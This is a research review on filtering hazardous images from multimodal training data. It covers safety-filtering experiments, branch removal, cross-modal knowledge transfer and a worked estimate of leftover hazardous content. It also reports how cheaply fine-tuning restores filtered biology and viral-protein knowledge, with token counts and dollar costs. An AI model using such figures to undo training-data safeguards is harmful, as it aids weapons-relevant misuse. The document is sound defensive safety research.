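In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how filtering training images affects an image generator's output. They trained the same generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images and gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them meant to elicit something unsafe. They labelled the training images with *LlavaGuard* (2024), an open classifier for violence, nudity, self-harm and similar categories. When the generator was trained on all 7.94 million images, 20.6 per cent of its output was unsafe. Removing the 1.2 per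 cent of images that LlavaGuard had flagged lowered this to 16.6 per cent, with no measurable loss of picture quality. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers removed another 14.7 per cent of the collection, but lowered the share of unsafe output only to 13.6 per cent.

Missed images don't seem to explain the unsafe images that the model still generated after filtering. Only 1.0 per cent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed were judged unsafe by a majority of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the generator combined elements of safe images into unsafe ones. The benefit of filtering was also fragile, since later fine-tuning on entirely safe images raised the share of unsafe outputs from the filtered model from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent.

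Nudity and sexual content in the output depended strongly on the training images, while hate and self-harm, which are more a matter of context, showed no clear relationship to them. It is uncertain which pattern technical diagrams would follow, because they contain specific visual knowledge, as nude pictures do, but their danger depends on what they explain. The experiment measured only which pictures the model produced, not what it could have explained in words.

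A classifier for technical hazards would need training examples, and these are scarce. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a content-moderation model, reports about 4.5 million training examples with images, against 45.2 million from open-source text. It also reports that public image datasets for moderation are fewer, smaller and narrower in subject than those for text. Examples of weapons-relevant diagrams are presumably scarcer still, and a public collection of them would itself be a hazard.

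Such a classifier seems feasible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks both user-submitted and system-generated images for biological risk. On test images, its recall (the share of violations it caught) and precision (the share of its flags that were right) were comparable to those of OpenAI's text monitors. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the test images conveyed their information through drawings or writing, which would be easier to assess.

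This monitor is a reasoning model that works on live requests. Running it over a training set would take a lot of compute, since OpenAI reports using more than a billion images for GPT-6 Astra. A classifier that needs less compute could select the suspicious images first, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist to select documents for their classifier. OpenAI has not said that it does this, and the GPT-4o card mentions only explicit content when it describes filtering the image-generation datasets.

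### Rules that combine image and text

A developer with both a text filter and an image classifier has to decide what to do when only one of them flags an item. *MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, removed an image if any one of several detectors flagged it, accepting some false positives in order to miss fewer unsafe images. This step removed 1.19 million images, and all the safety filtering together reduced the collection by 2.1 per cent.

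*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, uses the opposite rule for a different purpose. The company wanted to remove test questions from its training data, so that models could not score well just by remembering the answers. It removes a training example only if both the image and the text match a test item:

remove if s ≥ 0.95 and c ≥ 0.8.

Here, s measures how similar the two images are, and c is the share of the test item's short word sequences, normally four words long, that also occur in the training example. The procedure normally requires both to match, because many datasets legitimately reuse a picture with a new question, and a question such as "what is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts. For tests with no useful text, DatologyAI relies on the image and raises the threshold for s to at least 0.995. Across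 62 tests, the procedure removed 0.19 per cent of the training documents. DatologyAI chose its settings to catch as many leaks as possible, accepting some false positives, but it does not report what share of leaks the procedure catches.

It makes a large difference whether examples are removed when both filters flag them or when either does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text filter catches 70 per cent of hazardous examples and an image classifier catches 80 per cent, that each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Removing only the examples that both flag would eliminate 56 per cent of the hazardous ones and 0.25 per cent of the harmless ones. Removing every example that either flags would eliminate 94 per cent of the hazardous ones and almost 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

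DatologyAI's rule would be a poor choice for filtering hazardous content. A familiar image with different text is harmless when a developer is looking for leaked test questions, but a hazardous diagram with uninformative text is what a text filter misses. The rule also needs a list of known items to match, which exists for test questions but not for hazardous knowledge in general. A single classifier that sees the image and its text together would be better, because it could flag an ordinary photograph of equipment and an ordinary sentence that are hazardous in combination. It could also spare harmless pictures that look suspicious. OpenAI's image system already analyses images and prompts together to find malicious edits, but no one has published error rates for a joint filter on weapons-relevant training data.

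DatologyAI also points out that its procedure can't remove what the underlying language model memorised before it saw any images. Likewise, if a developer attaches an image encoder to a language model trained on unfiltered text, even careful filtering of the images won't remove what the model learned from that text.

### Confining a concept to a removable part

A developer could try to control where in the model the content of hazardous images ends up, instead of deleting the images. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with a separate set of parameters, called a branch, for concepts the finished model should not produce, and detached the branch after training.

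The researchers use a language model to split each caption in two. The description of the restricted concept goes to the removable branch, and the description of everything else, such as lighting, material and background, goes to a shared branch. They illustrate this with handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 are permitted, 5 to 9 are restricted, and thick strokes occur only among the restricted digits. After they remove the branch for restricted digits, the model can draw a thick 3, which was not in its training data, but not a 7.

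The researchers also tested the method on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. They restricted eleven categories, including weapons and some harmless subjects chosen for the test, and a multimodal model placed about 38 per cent of the images in one of them. The table shows how often each model produced a restricted concept when asked, and how well it followed permitted prompts on two tests.

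| Training | Restricted concept produced | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Permitted images only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| All images, restricted branch removed | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

Deleting the images was therefore safer than removing the branch, but it reduced quality more. Removing the branch makes most sense when the restricted material is a large part of the data, as it was here. Weapons-relevant diagrams are probably a tiny share of any collection, so a developer would lose little by deleting them and would have less reason to accept the higher leak rate.

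The method still requires finding the restricted images. The developer has to name the restricted concepts before training, and something has to label the examples. If the labelling model mistakes a restricted image for a permitted one, the image's content goes into the shared parameters and stays there. Sundara Rajan and colleagues studied only image generation, where a concept is something a viewer can recognise, such as a cartoon character. A technical procedure is harder to separate from the general knowledge around it, and they did not test whether removing a branch would stop a model from describing such a procedure in words.

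## Whether visual-only hazardous content is too sparse to matter

One argument that unfiltered images and video make little difference is that they contain little hazardous information that isn't also in text. Specialists write down most hazardous knowledge, so a text filter can find it, and a model learns little from material that is rare in its training data. If all of this is true, a developer can leave images unfiltered and lose almost none of the protection from text filtering.

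The argument that visual-only hazardous content is too sparse to matter depends mostly on whether a model can learn a crucial step from a handful of pictures. If it can, their tiny share of the training data hardly matters. Even if specialists left a good deal unwritten, the argument could still hold, because cameras might seldom have captured it.

### Knowledge that people don't write down

Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. This knowledge only partly overlaps with visual-only content. A film shows the order of someone's movements and what the result looks like, but not why the person waited before the next step. People can also put some tacit knowledge into words when asked. O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions in WMDP-Bio, all of which are text, as covering historical,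 technical and tacit knowledge. So evidence that dangerous work requires tacit knowledge supports concern about unfiltered images and video only to the extent that a camera can record that knowledge.

A large trial gives some idea of how much demonstrations help beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. 76 of them could use the internet, including YouTube, and the other 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers.

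Only five people in the internet group and four in the group with access to the models finished the three central tasks, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

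Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey skills such as sterile handling and judging cells by eye better than text does. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. People can evidently learn some skills of this kind from public material, very likely including video.

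The trial counted YouTube searches and asked participants for ratings, but it didn't measure what anyone learned from a video. On the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes for this analysis, people who searched YouTube more tended to do better, with each increase of one standard deviation in searches associated with 1.45 times the odds of success. The uncertainty interval runs from 0.96 to 2.18, so this could be chance, and more motivated participants may have searched more. The search counts also don't show whether viewers learned from the pictures or from the narration, which a text filter could screen in a transcript.

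Better written information would have helped with some of the obstacles in the trial, which had little to do with manual skill or visual observation. In one of the harder tasks, participants had to choose materials and analyse genetic sequences, and the language models often gave them wrong answers about both.

A model trained on public videos may also add little, since anyone can watch them. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that a model with a search tool probably gives limited extra help to someone who could search without it. But a model that has learned from the videos might still be useful for combining them or answering follow-up questions. Many of the papers that a text filter removes are also public, so a developer who thinks those papers are worth removing can't dismiss the videos just because they are public.

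The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult questions written by experts. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, 172 of the 279 questions (62 per cent) require an image. This shows that practical virology involves interpreting what one sees, which matters for users who attach photographs to their questions. But it doesn't establish how much of the necessary knowledge a model could learn only from pictures, because the test supplies the images and a textbook may well explain in words how to interpret them. The share of questions with images is also no guide to the share of training data that is visual, since the test's designers chose the questions.

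### How rare the pictures are

The text-only filtering studies don't count visual-only hazardous content, so they can't be used to estimate how rare it is. The builders of image collections mostly looked for nudity, violence and similar content, so the shares they removed don't measure how common hazardous technical diagrams are.

The text studies suggest a loose upper limit on how common hazardous images are. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged 8.4 per cent of web documents, many of them presumably off-topic. Their target was also much broader than weapons, since it included scientific papers that could supply harmless exam questions. If images followed the same pattern, a few per cent at most would bear on the broad subject, and far fewer would show anything dangerous. But images may not follow it, because the share would depend on the collection. Scanned journals could contain a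 good deal of relevant material, whereas shopping photographs would contain almost none.

Even a tiny share of a large dataset can be a large number of images. If one in a million images in a billion-image dataset were hazardous, there would be a thousand of them. Some would probably be copies of the same figure, which would give a model several chances to learn it.

A useful audit would have to count the images that concern the subject, establish how many contain a detail that the accompanying words leave out, and check whether any other text that survives the filter supplies that detail. The last step is the hardest, because it means searching the whole collection for each detail. The losses Yang and colleagues measured in captions give a rough idea of what the words next to a picture omit. A scientific paper would usually leave out less, because its text discusses the figures at length.

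### How little leftover data restores an ability

Rare hazardous images matter only if a model can learn from them, and text filters offer some evidence on this because they always miss something. Rathi and Radford tested what happens when a filter makes more mistakes. They took the labels from their best medical classifier and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless ones as medical. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. If the classifier is right a fraction a of the time and the researchers flip a fraction r of its labels, the new error rate is

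error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The classifier was about 89 per cent accurate, so flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 per cent. The first few extra mistakes made the filter much less effective and further mistakes made less and less difference, so a small leak does the most harm to a very accurate filter.

This result suggests that even a few unfiltered images could do harm, but the comparison is inexact. Unfiltered images would only leave hazardous material in, whereas the random flips also removed harmless text. The researchers also measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which may not show up in exam scores. Even without added noise, their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Some medical text must therefore have got through, yet the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

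The model trained with document filtering seems to have learned something from the medical fragments that the filter left behind. It did about as badly as the others on those two exams, but it gave better free-form answers to health questions than the models trained with token filtering.

Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with much that is harmless, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. The models did somewhat worse on everything, however. A developer could likewise delete any image that looks even slightly suspicious. If hazardous images are as rare as the sceptic believes, this might not remove much of the collection.

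Another approach is to reduce the effect of hazardous examples that labelling misses. Gradient routing, like the removable branch that Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested, confines what the model learns from labelled examples to parameters that the developer can delete. Rathi and Radford note that this could in principle work even with imperfect labels, because the model may learn to treat unlabelled examples like the labelled ones. What the model learns from an unlabelled diagram might then be stored in the same parameters as what it learns from labelled text on the same subject, if the model associates the two.

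The classic example of a model learning from scraps is GPT-2, which picked up some French from fragments in English text. Rathi and Radford quote a typical one, in which an English speaker says he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no fool. But French is an unusually favourable case. The same common words and grammar recur across many scraps, which reinforce one another, and the surrounding English often hints at the meaning. A technical detail, by contrast, might appear in one picture and nowhere else. GPT-2's French was also basic, and the researchers used the prompt to elicit it.

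Material that is only related to the missing subject seems to help much less. The training data for O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model included documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, with extra ones added to keep the amount of science similar. The model did only slightly better than the strongly filtered one on the cloze questions, and slightly worse on multiple choice. By analogy, images probably wouldn't restore much hazardous knowledge if they showed only ordinary biology and not the missing facts.

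### What the protein models show about rare data

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give more exact figures in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study of models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Researchers can write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters, and the model learns by filling in hidden letters. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without various groups of viral proteins.

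Rare data mattered a good deal. Proteins from viruses that infect humans made up only 0.11 per cent of the training entries and were scattered through training, but removing them raised the 650-million-parameter model's prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, a standard unit for such errors. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 42 times as many entries, raised it by 0.161 nats, so the proteins from human-infecting viruses accounted for nearly two thirds of the effect. Much of this came from a single family of viruses whose proteins the unfiltered models predict unusually well, so rare data may be most useful when it is very regular.

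When the researchers removed data on only some groups of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those groups and not at others. This fits the result from the weak text filter and is good news for developers who filter, because a model can't easily infer the missing material from related data.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford found for text. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the trend could reverse at larger sizes.

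The lost ability was cheap to restore. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, and models of every size caught up with their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. This doesn't include the cost of finding the data, but most protein sequences are public. On proteins from viruses that infect humans, the 650-million-parameter model had caught up by the first check, after about 130 million tokens.

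It is unclear how this would change with model size. The larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining data to catch up, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite with text. This may be because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger language models trained on more.

Fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed also narrowed the gap between the largest filtered model and the unfiltered one, but only from about 0.12 to 0.09. When the researchers trained the filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, its score on viral ones rose from 0.141 to 0.214, enough to close 63 per cent of the original gap. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training. Harmless images could likewise improve a filtered model's general skills and make the gap seem to close more than it did, which is another reason to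 train the unfiltered model on them too.

Maiwald and colleagues also say that the language models in *Deep Ignorance* took up to 305 million tokens to recover, at a cost of about $50. But in that paper, O'Brien and colleagues report this figure as an amount of fine-tuning that their filtered models resisted. The attack stopped before the models had caught up, so $50 is the cost of the attack, and full recovery would presumably cost more.

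### A worked estimate

A rough calculation shows which of these uncertainties matter most. The effective dose is the amount of concentrated text that would teach a model as much as the hazardous images do:

effective dose = visual tokens × hazardous share × share that no text states × transfer rate.

A billion images at 256 visual tokens each come to 256 billion tokens. The image count is the lower limit OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra, and the Meta and Oxford experiments used 256 tokens per image. The other values in the table are assumptions, with wide ranges because so little has been measured.

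| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | 256 billion | 256 billion | 256 billion |
| Hazardous share | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share that no text states | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Transfer rate | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Effective dose in tokens | 13 | 51,000 | 64 million |

With the middle values, the collection contains 10,000 hazardous images, or 2.56 million visual tokens. A tenth of those tokens, 256,000, hold content that appears in no text. A fifth of that content carries over into words, which leaves about 51,000 tokens.

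The fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, roughly 6,000 times the middle estimate and about five times the high one. If the other middle values are right, about 6 per cent of all visual tokens would have to be hazardous to match the attack, which is hard to believe. On these numbers, unfiltered images would not restore a model's general knowledge of the subject.

The answer changes if the ability is narrower. A model might need far fewer than 305 million tokens to learn a single procedure, particularly if it already understands the science behind it. If 100,000 tokens, about a book's worth, were enough, the middle estimate would be half the required amount and the high estimate would be 640 times the required amount. To reach 100,000 tokens with the other middle values unchanged, the hazardous share would have to be only 2 in 100,000, or 20,000 images in a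 billion.

The hazardous share is the largest unknown in the formula, with an assumed range that covers a factor of 10,000. The restoring dose is next, since the two values used here differ by a factor of about 3,000. The assumed ranges are narrower for the share not stated in any text (a factor of 50) and the transfer rate (a factor of 10). The transfer rate matters least unless it is close to zero, in which case the other numbers hardly matter.

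Developers could fairly easily estimate what share of images is hazardous. If they checked 150,000 randomly chosen images and found no hazardous ones, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the share was below 2 in 100,000. They would need reviewers who could recognise a hazardous image without a caption, and they would have to repeat the check for each source of images, because a small archive full of relevant diagrams could barely change the average for the whole collection.

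The formula is crude in several ways. It assumes that the text filter removes none of the visual-only content, which biases the estimate upward because a revealing caption would often get an image deleted. It counts blank background as if it were as informative as the drawing. It uses the transfer rate to convert visual tokens into an equivalent amount of text, although that rate compares accuracy on test questions. It also assumes that learning is additive, so a thousand copies of one diagram count as much as a thousand different diagrams.

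### Scattered pictures and concentrated text

The comparison with fine-tuning is also limited because a model may learn different amounts from the same material depending on when and how it sees it. In the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, each training step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, all on the missing subject, so every step changed the model in roughly the same direction. The papers also came at the end of training, so no later training could weaken what the model had learned from them.

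Hazardous images would be spread much more thinly. The protein models processed about 2 million tokens per pretraining step, the equivalent of about 8,000 images. At the table's middle values, a hazardous image would appear only about once every 12 steps, even if the training data consisted entirely of images. The model would adjust to it and to thousands of unrelated images at once, and later steps could partly undo what the model learned from it.

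The protein study suggests that training data has a much larger effect when it is concentrated. Viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8 per cent of the training entries. If they were of average length, the unfiltered models saw about 15 billion tokens of them during pretraining. The filtered models caught up after fine-tuning on less than a tenth of that amount. This may be partly because the unfiltered models had learned most of what they could from these proteins long before training ended. Still, the result suggests that scattered images would have to supply more hazardous material than a fine-tuning attack does to have the same effect, which gives some support to the sceptic's view that such images are too sparse to matter.

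Scattered exposure has the advantage that some of it comes early. A model that sees a few relevant images early might interpret later material differently, but nobody can infer the size of that effect from the experiment in which Rathi and Radford left all the early text unfiltered.

Fine-tuning data also covers a subject systematically, whereas leftover images cover whatever people happened to photograph or draw. A thousand such images might show parts of many procedures without showing any procedure in full. But someone missing only one step of a procedure would need only the image that showed it. An average dose can't capture that risk, and a broad exam probably wouldn't either, because one more correct answer on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept raises the score by about a tenth of a percentage point.

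## Whether facts learned from images can be recalled in words

A model that has learned something from a picture still has to put it into words to answer a text-only query. The estimate of the effective dose assumed that between 5 and 50 per cent of what a model learns from images carries over into words. Measured transfer rates range more widely, from almost nothing to about two thirds. They were higher when a model had learned to name what it saw than when it had learned to draw what it was told to. All the experiments used harmless facts, mostly invented, and none tested recall of a procedure.

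### Colours missing from the captions

An early experiment tested a small-scale problem similar to the filtering dispute, using the colours of everyday things. Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021), in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, listed 109 things with a typical colour, such as lemons and elephants. They trained BERT, an early language model, on 4.7 million captions, either alone or with their 2.9 million pictures. For a second set of models, they first removed every example whose caption mentioned one of the listed things together with a colour, about 6 per cent of the captions. The remaining data could still include pictures of lemons, but not captions that called a lemon yellow.

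The researchers then asked the models to fill in each colour without showing them a picture. The model trained on unfiltered captions alone was right 72.4 per cent of the time, and filtering reduced this to 46.0 per cent. Adding pictures to the filtered captions raised it to 54.1 per cent. The leak fraction was therefore

(54.1 − 46.0) / (72.4 − 46.0) ≈ 0.31.

The pictures restored a little under a third of what the filter had removed. This figure is imprecise because scores typically varied by 6 to 11 points with the wording of the question. With unfiltered captions, adding pictures raised the score by only 2 points, which suggests that pictures help mainly where the text is missing.

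Colour is about the easiest case for this kind of learning. Nearly every picture of a lemon shows its colour, and the model could learn what yellow looks like from captioned pictures of other things. But a crucial step in a procedure might appear in only one picture.

Norlund and colleagues also tried a method they compare to imagination. They used CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn the question into features like those of a picture, and gave these to the model along with the question. With these features, the model trained on filtered captions and pictures scored 73.3 per cent, slightly more than the model trained on unfiltered captions alone. However, the researchers had not filtered CLIP's own training data, so some of the missing colours may have come from captions there.

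### Naming people from a description

Newer experiments avoid this problem by using facts that cannot already be in a model's training data. Wen and colleagues, in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people, each with a name, a favourite number and an appearance of their own. They used other models to generate 100 portraits and 100 written descriptions of each person for training, and one more of each for testing. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to give a person's name, training some only on the portraits and others only on the descriptions.

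The 4-billion-parameter models that learned from portraits could name everyone from a new portrait. Given a new written description, they named 62 to 68 per cent of the people, depending on what else the researchers had taught them. Models that learned from descriptions could name everyone from a new description, but only about 35 per cent from a portrait. Guessing would have been right about 1 per cent of the time, so a good deal of what the models learned carried over in both directions.

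Larger models did better in both media, but the transfer rate hardly changed between 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Showing a model a new portrait each time, instead of repeating the same one, also had little effect on the rate, but it made the model much more accurate overall. With a single repeated portrait, accuracy began to fall after about 25 passes. A thousand copies of one diagram would therefore probably teach a model less than a thousand different diagrams would, contrary to the assumption in the effective-dose formula.

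The models got better at putting facts learned from images into words when the researchers added captioned portraits of similar invented people, but not when they added captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Captions helped only if they closely matched the subject. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, because a text filter would probably remove such captions of hazardous images, unless a model writes them after filtering.

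The description test was easier than open recall. The prompt described a friend's face, hair and clothes and asked for the friend's name, so the model only had to recognise the friend. The name had also been in the training text from the start, so the model only had to learn from pictures which appearance belonged to which name. The equivalent for paper folding would be to describe a finished crane and ask what it is called, not to ask how to fold one.

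The favourite numbers provide a harder test. Wen and colleagues trained some models to give both the name and the number when shown a portrait, and these models did both perfectly. Given only the name, they produced the right number 7 per cent of the time. Models that had learned the same facts from written descriptions did almost no better, at 8 per cent, so the low score does not show a specific failure to turn visual knowledge into words. Neither group had been trained to go from a name to a number.

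Models were better at combining a face learned from pictures with a fact learned from text. The researchers taught one model to name people from portraits and, separately, to give each named person's number in writing. It then gave the right number for 65 per cent of new portraits and 27 per cent of new descriptions. A model that had learned the names from descriptions rather than portraits gave the right number for only 11 per cent of new descriptions. This matters for filtering because the filtered text still contains much ordinary science, which a model might connect with something it has seen.

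In a last experiment, the researchers printed each person's favourite number on the portrait but trained the model only to give the name, so nothing rewarded it for learning the number. The model still came to predict the name slightly better when the portrait carried the right number than when it carried someone else's. After 100 passes, this difference distinguished right numbers from wrong ones about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Training a model to predict words can therefore leave a trace of things in the picture that the words never mention, but this trace was so weak that the researchers almost never got the model to state a number.

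### Drawing without describing

Many recent models are also trained to generate images, and this training rewards learning details that captions leave out. Aerni and colleagues tested whether such a model can describe what it can draw. They asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce the posters of nine well-known films from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in writing. They chose posters because websites often show them but rarely describe them in detail.

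Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a checklist for each poster and graded the results, which the researchers verified by hand. The generated images failed about 6 per cent of the requirements and the descriptions failed 45 per cent. Roughly three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were details that ChatGPT-5 had made up or got wrong. For example, it drew the hero of one *Harry Potter* poster holding a sword but wrote that he was holding a wand.

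The researchers' checklist probably exaggerates the gap. Whenever an early answer included a character or object that wasn't on the poster, they added a requirement that it be absent. Nearly all these inventions came from the written descriptions, which then lost marks for them. Even so, smaller errors of detail were about five times as common in the descriptions as in the images. ChatGPT-5 may also have read about some of the posters, so it is unclear how much of what it got right in writing came from pictures.

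To control what the models had read, Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. They then asked multiple-choice questions about each person's eyes, hair and accessories. The models drew these features correctly about three times as often as they chose the right written answer, and their choices were barely better than guessing, which would score around 20 per cent. The researchers had changed only the language-model part of each system, so the faces were stored in parameters that the models also use for text, but this was not enough to make the knowledge available in words.

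In another test, the researchers gave made-up names to shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models could draw new combinations of them correctly, so they had not simply memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 per cent of its drawings. But when asked in words what the made-up name for a position meant, it was right less often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For shapes, it did a little better than guessing, with 23 per cent correct against an expected 14 per cent.

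The most direct test comes from *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented 350 facts of seven kinds, including the number on a player's jersey, the shape of a badge and the arrangement of stripes on a flag. They taught these facts to three models that both read and generate images, using about 25 pictures per fact. For example, a prompt might ask for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey, paired with a training picture that showed the number 10. No text mentioned the number, so it was visual-only content in the strict sense. The researchers then asked the models for the number in a text-only query.

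On average, the models answered 9, 15 and 20 per cent of the questions correctly, while guessing would have scored 16 per cent. They drew 31, 54 and 61 per cent of the facts correctly. The best model, SenseNova-U1, drew the right jersey number 88 per cent of the time but never gave it in words. It showed some sign of transfer on questions about which of two countries on a map was larger, scoring 68 per cent against 50 for guessing.

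Li and colleagues describe this as direct but uneven transfer, which overstates the result for the two models that scored below the guessing rate. SenseNova-U1 scored 20 per cent in words and 61 per cent in pictures, and dividing the first by the second gives a transfer rate of about 33 per cent. But guessing could account for 16 of the 20 points in words. If only the other 4 reflect knowledge, the rate is about 7 per cent.

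A smaller experiment found a similar separation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, taught three models about 100 new or deliberately altered facts, such as calling a banana an apple. Learning an altered fact by answering questions about images hardly changed what the models drew, and learning it by drawing hardly changed their answers. Slightly more carried over when the facts were entirely new. All the questions came with an image, so the experiment doesn't measure recall from words alone, but it shows that the two skills can remain separate even when the model has an image to help it answer.

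### Learning from fragments

If images contain hazardous knowledge at all, it is probably scattered across many of them, and each might show too little to identify the subject. In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine such fragments. They took 20 pictures each of foods, animals and landmarks and gave every picture a meaningless code, such as "ar957". They then cut the pictures into 4, 16 or 64 pieces and fine-tuned models to give a picture's code when shown a single piece of it.

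To test a model, the researchers ranked the 20 codes by the probability the model assigned to each. A rank of 0 means the right code came first, and guessing gives an average of 9.5. When shown the whole picture, which was not in their training data, most models had an average rank near 0, and the worst result was below 3. The models could evidently connect the pieces with the whole. When the researchers removed the pieces that gave the subject away and trained only on the ambiguous ones, the models still did better than chance.

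Results were weaker when the researchers gave the model only a word, such as "pizza" or "cat". The model had to link the code to the thing in general, not only to the look of a particular picture. Some models did this well, but others struggled even after training on uncut pictures. Cutting the pictures into 4 pieces helped, perhaps because it added variety. With 64 pieces, most models did little better than guessing on foods and animals. The effect also came and went during training and appeared only at certain learning rates. Even when the right code rose in the ranking, a model often answered with a different one.

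All the pieces of a picture had the same code, which made it easier for the model to connect them. Scattered images of a real procedure would rarely share such a distinctive label, and if they did, a filter could use it to find them.

### Concepts that emerge only with further training

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests whether learning to draw a concept helps a model answer questions about it, either immediately or after further training. The researchers used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, so that they could control exactly what was in each model's training data. In one set of runs, they removed a concept, such as yellow, from all the captions and questions but kept it in the image-generation data. The model could learn to draw a yellow cube when prompted, but it was never trained to describe one or answer questions about one.

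The researchers then showed each model new scenes and asked about the missing concept. For colours, shapes, sizes and spatial relations, models that had learned the concept by drawing did about as badly as control models trained without it, but learning to draw scenes of four or more objects helped slightly with counting. Learning sizes, counts and spatial relations by answering questions made models somewhat better at drawing them, but learning colours or shapes this way did not.

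These questions came with a picture, which should have made them easier than text-only questions. But the models had never been trained to use the word "yellow" in an answer. A large commercial model would not have this handicap, because it would already have learned most of the vocabulary needed to describe a procedure from trillions of words of filtered text.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept, and tested them every 200 steps. Models that had learned a colour or shape by drawing learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control models, and their accuracy over this stage was 13 to 27 percentage points higher on average. So what the models learned from drawing helped them answer questions, but only after they had some practice.

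### Why the results differ

The experiments that found good transfer mostly kept the answer the same and changed the question. Wen and colleagues' models had practised writing the names, and the test only replaced the portrait with a description. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with codes was similar. In the drawing experiments, the models received the same name in training and in the test, but the test required them to answer in words instead of a picture, and they had never practised writing that answer.

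Aerni and colleagues compare this with the "reversal curse", a known weakness of language models. A model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name the mother's child, because the training text states the relationship in only one direction. Similarly, a website is more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster. If this explanation is right, models fail because they were trained on too few examples of titles followed by such descriptions, not because they store images and text in completely separate places.

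There is good evidence that models share some representations between media. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) gave models written examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and extracted the internal vector that summarised it. When they inserted this vector while a model was processing a picture, the model often performed the task on the picture. The best of their three models was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers put the written examples in the prompt instead. But the vector specified the task, and the model could use facts it already had, such as the names of capitals, so the experiment does not show whether a model can retrieve a fact it has encountered only in pictures.

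Training a model to answer questions about images doesn't seem to enable it to recall in words what it learned from them. *A Failure of Imagination* (2026) found that language models given such training did no better on geometry problems stated in words than the same models without it. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) found that even within a single conversation, once a model could no longer access an image, it could reliably recover a fact from it only if the fact had already been put into words.

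Models also recall some kinds of fact better than others. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, they did best on sizes and, after extra training, on shapes, but almost never recalled jersey numbers or book titles in words. Badges had only five possible shapes, compared with a hundred possible jersey numbers, and titles had to be right nearly letter for letter. Exact and arbitrary details seem hardest to carry over from images to words, although Janus-Pro did badly even with four simple positions.

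Results depend on whether the question gives the model a useful cue. A full description of a face is a better cue than a name because it resembles the portrait the model learned from. The models in the face experiment did little better than guessing even on multiple-choice questions, which should also help. A model that can generate images may be able to produce its own cue by drawing what it is asked about before it answers.

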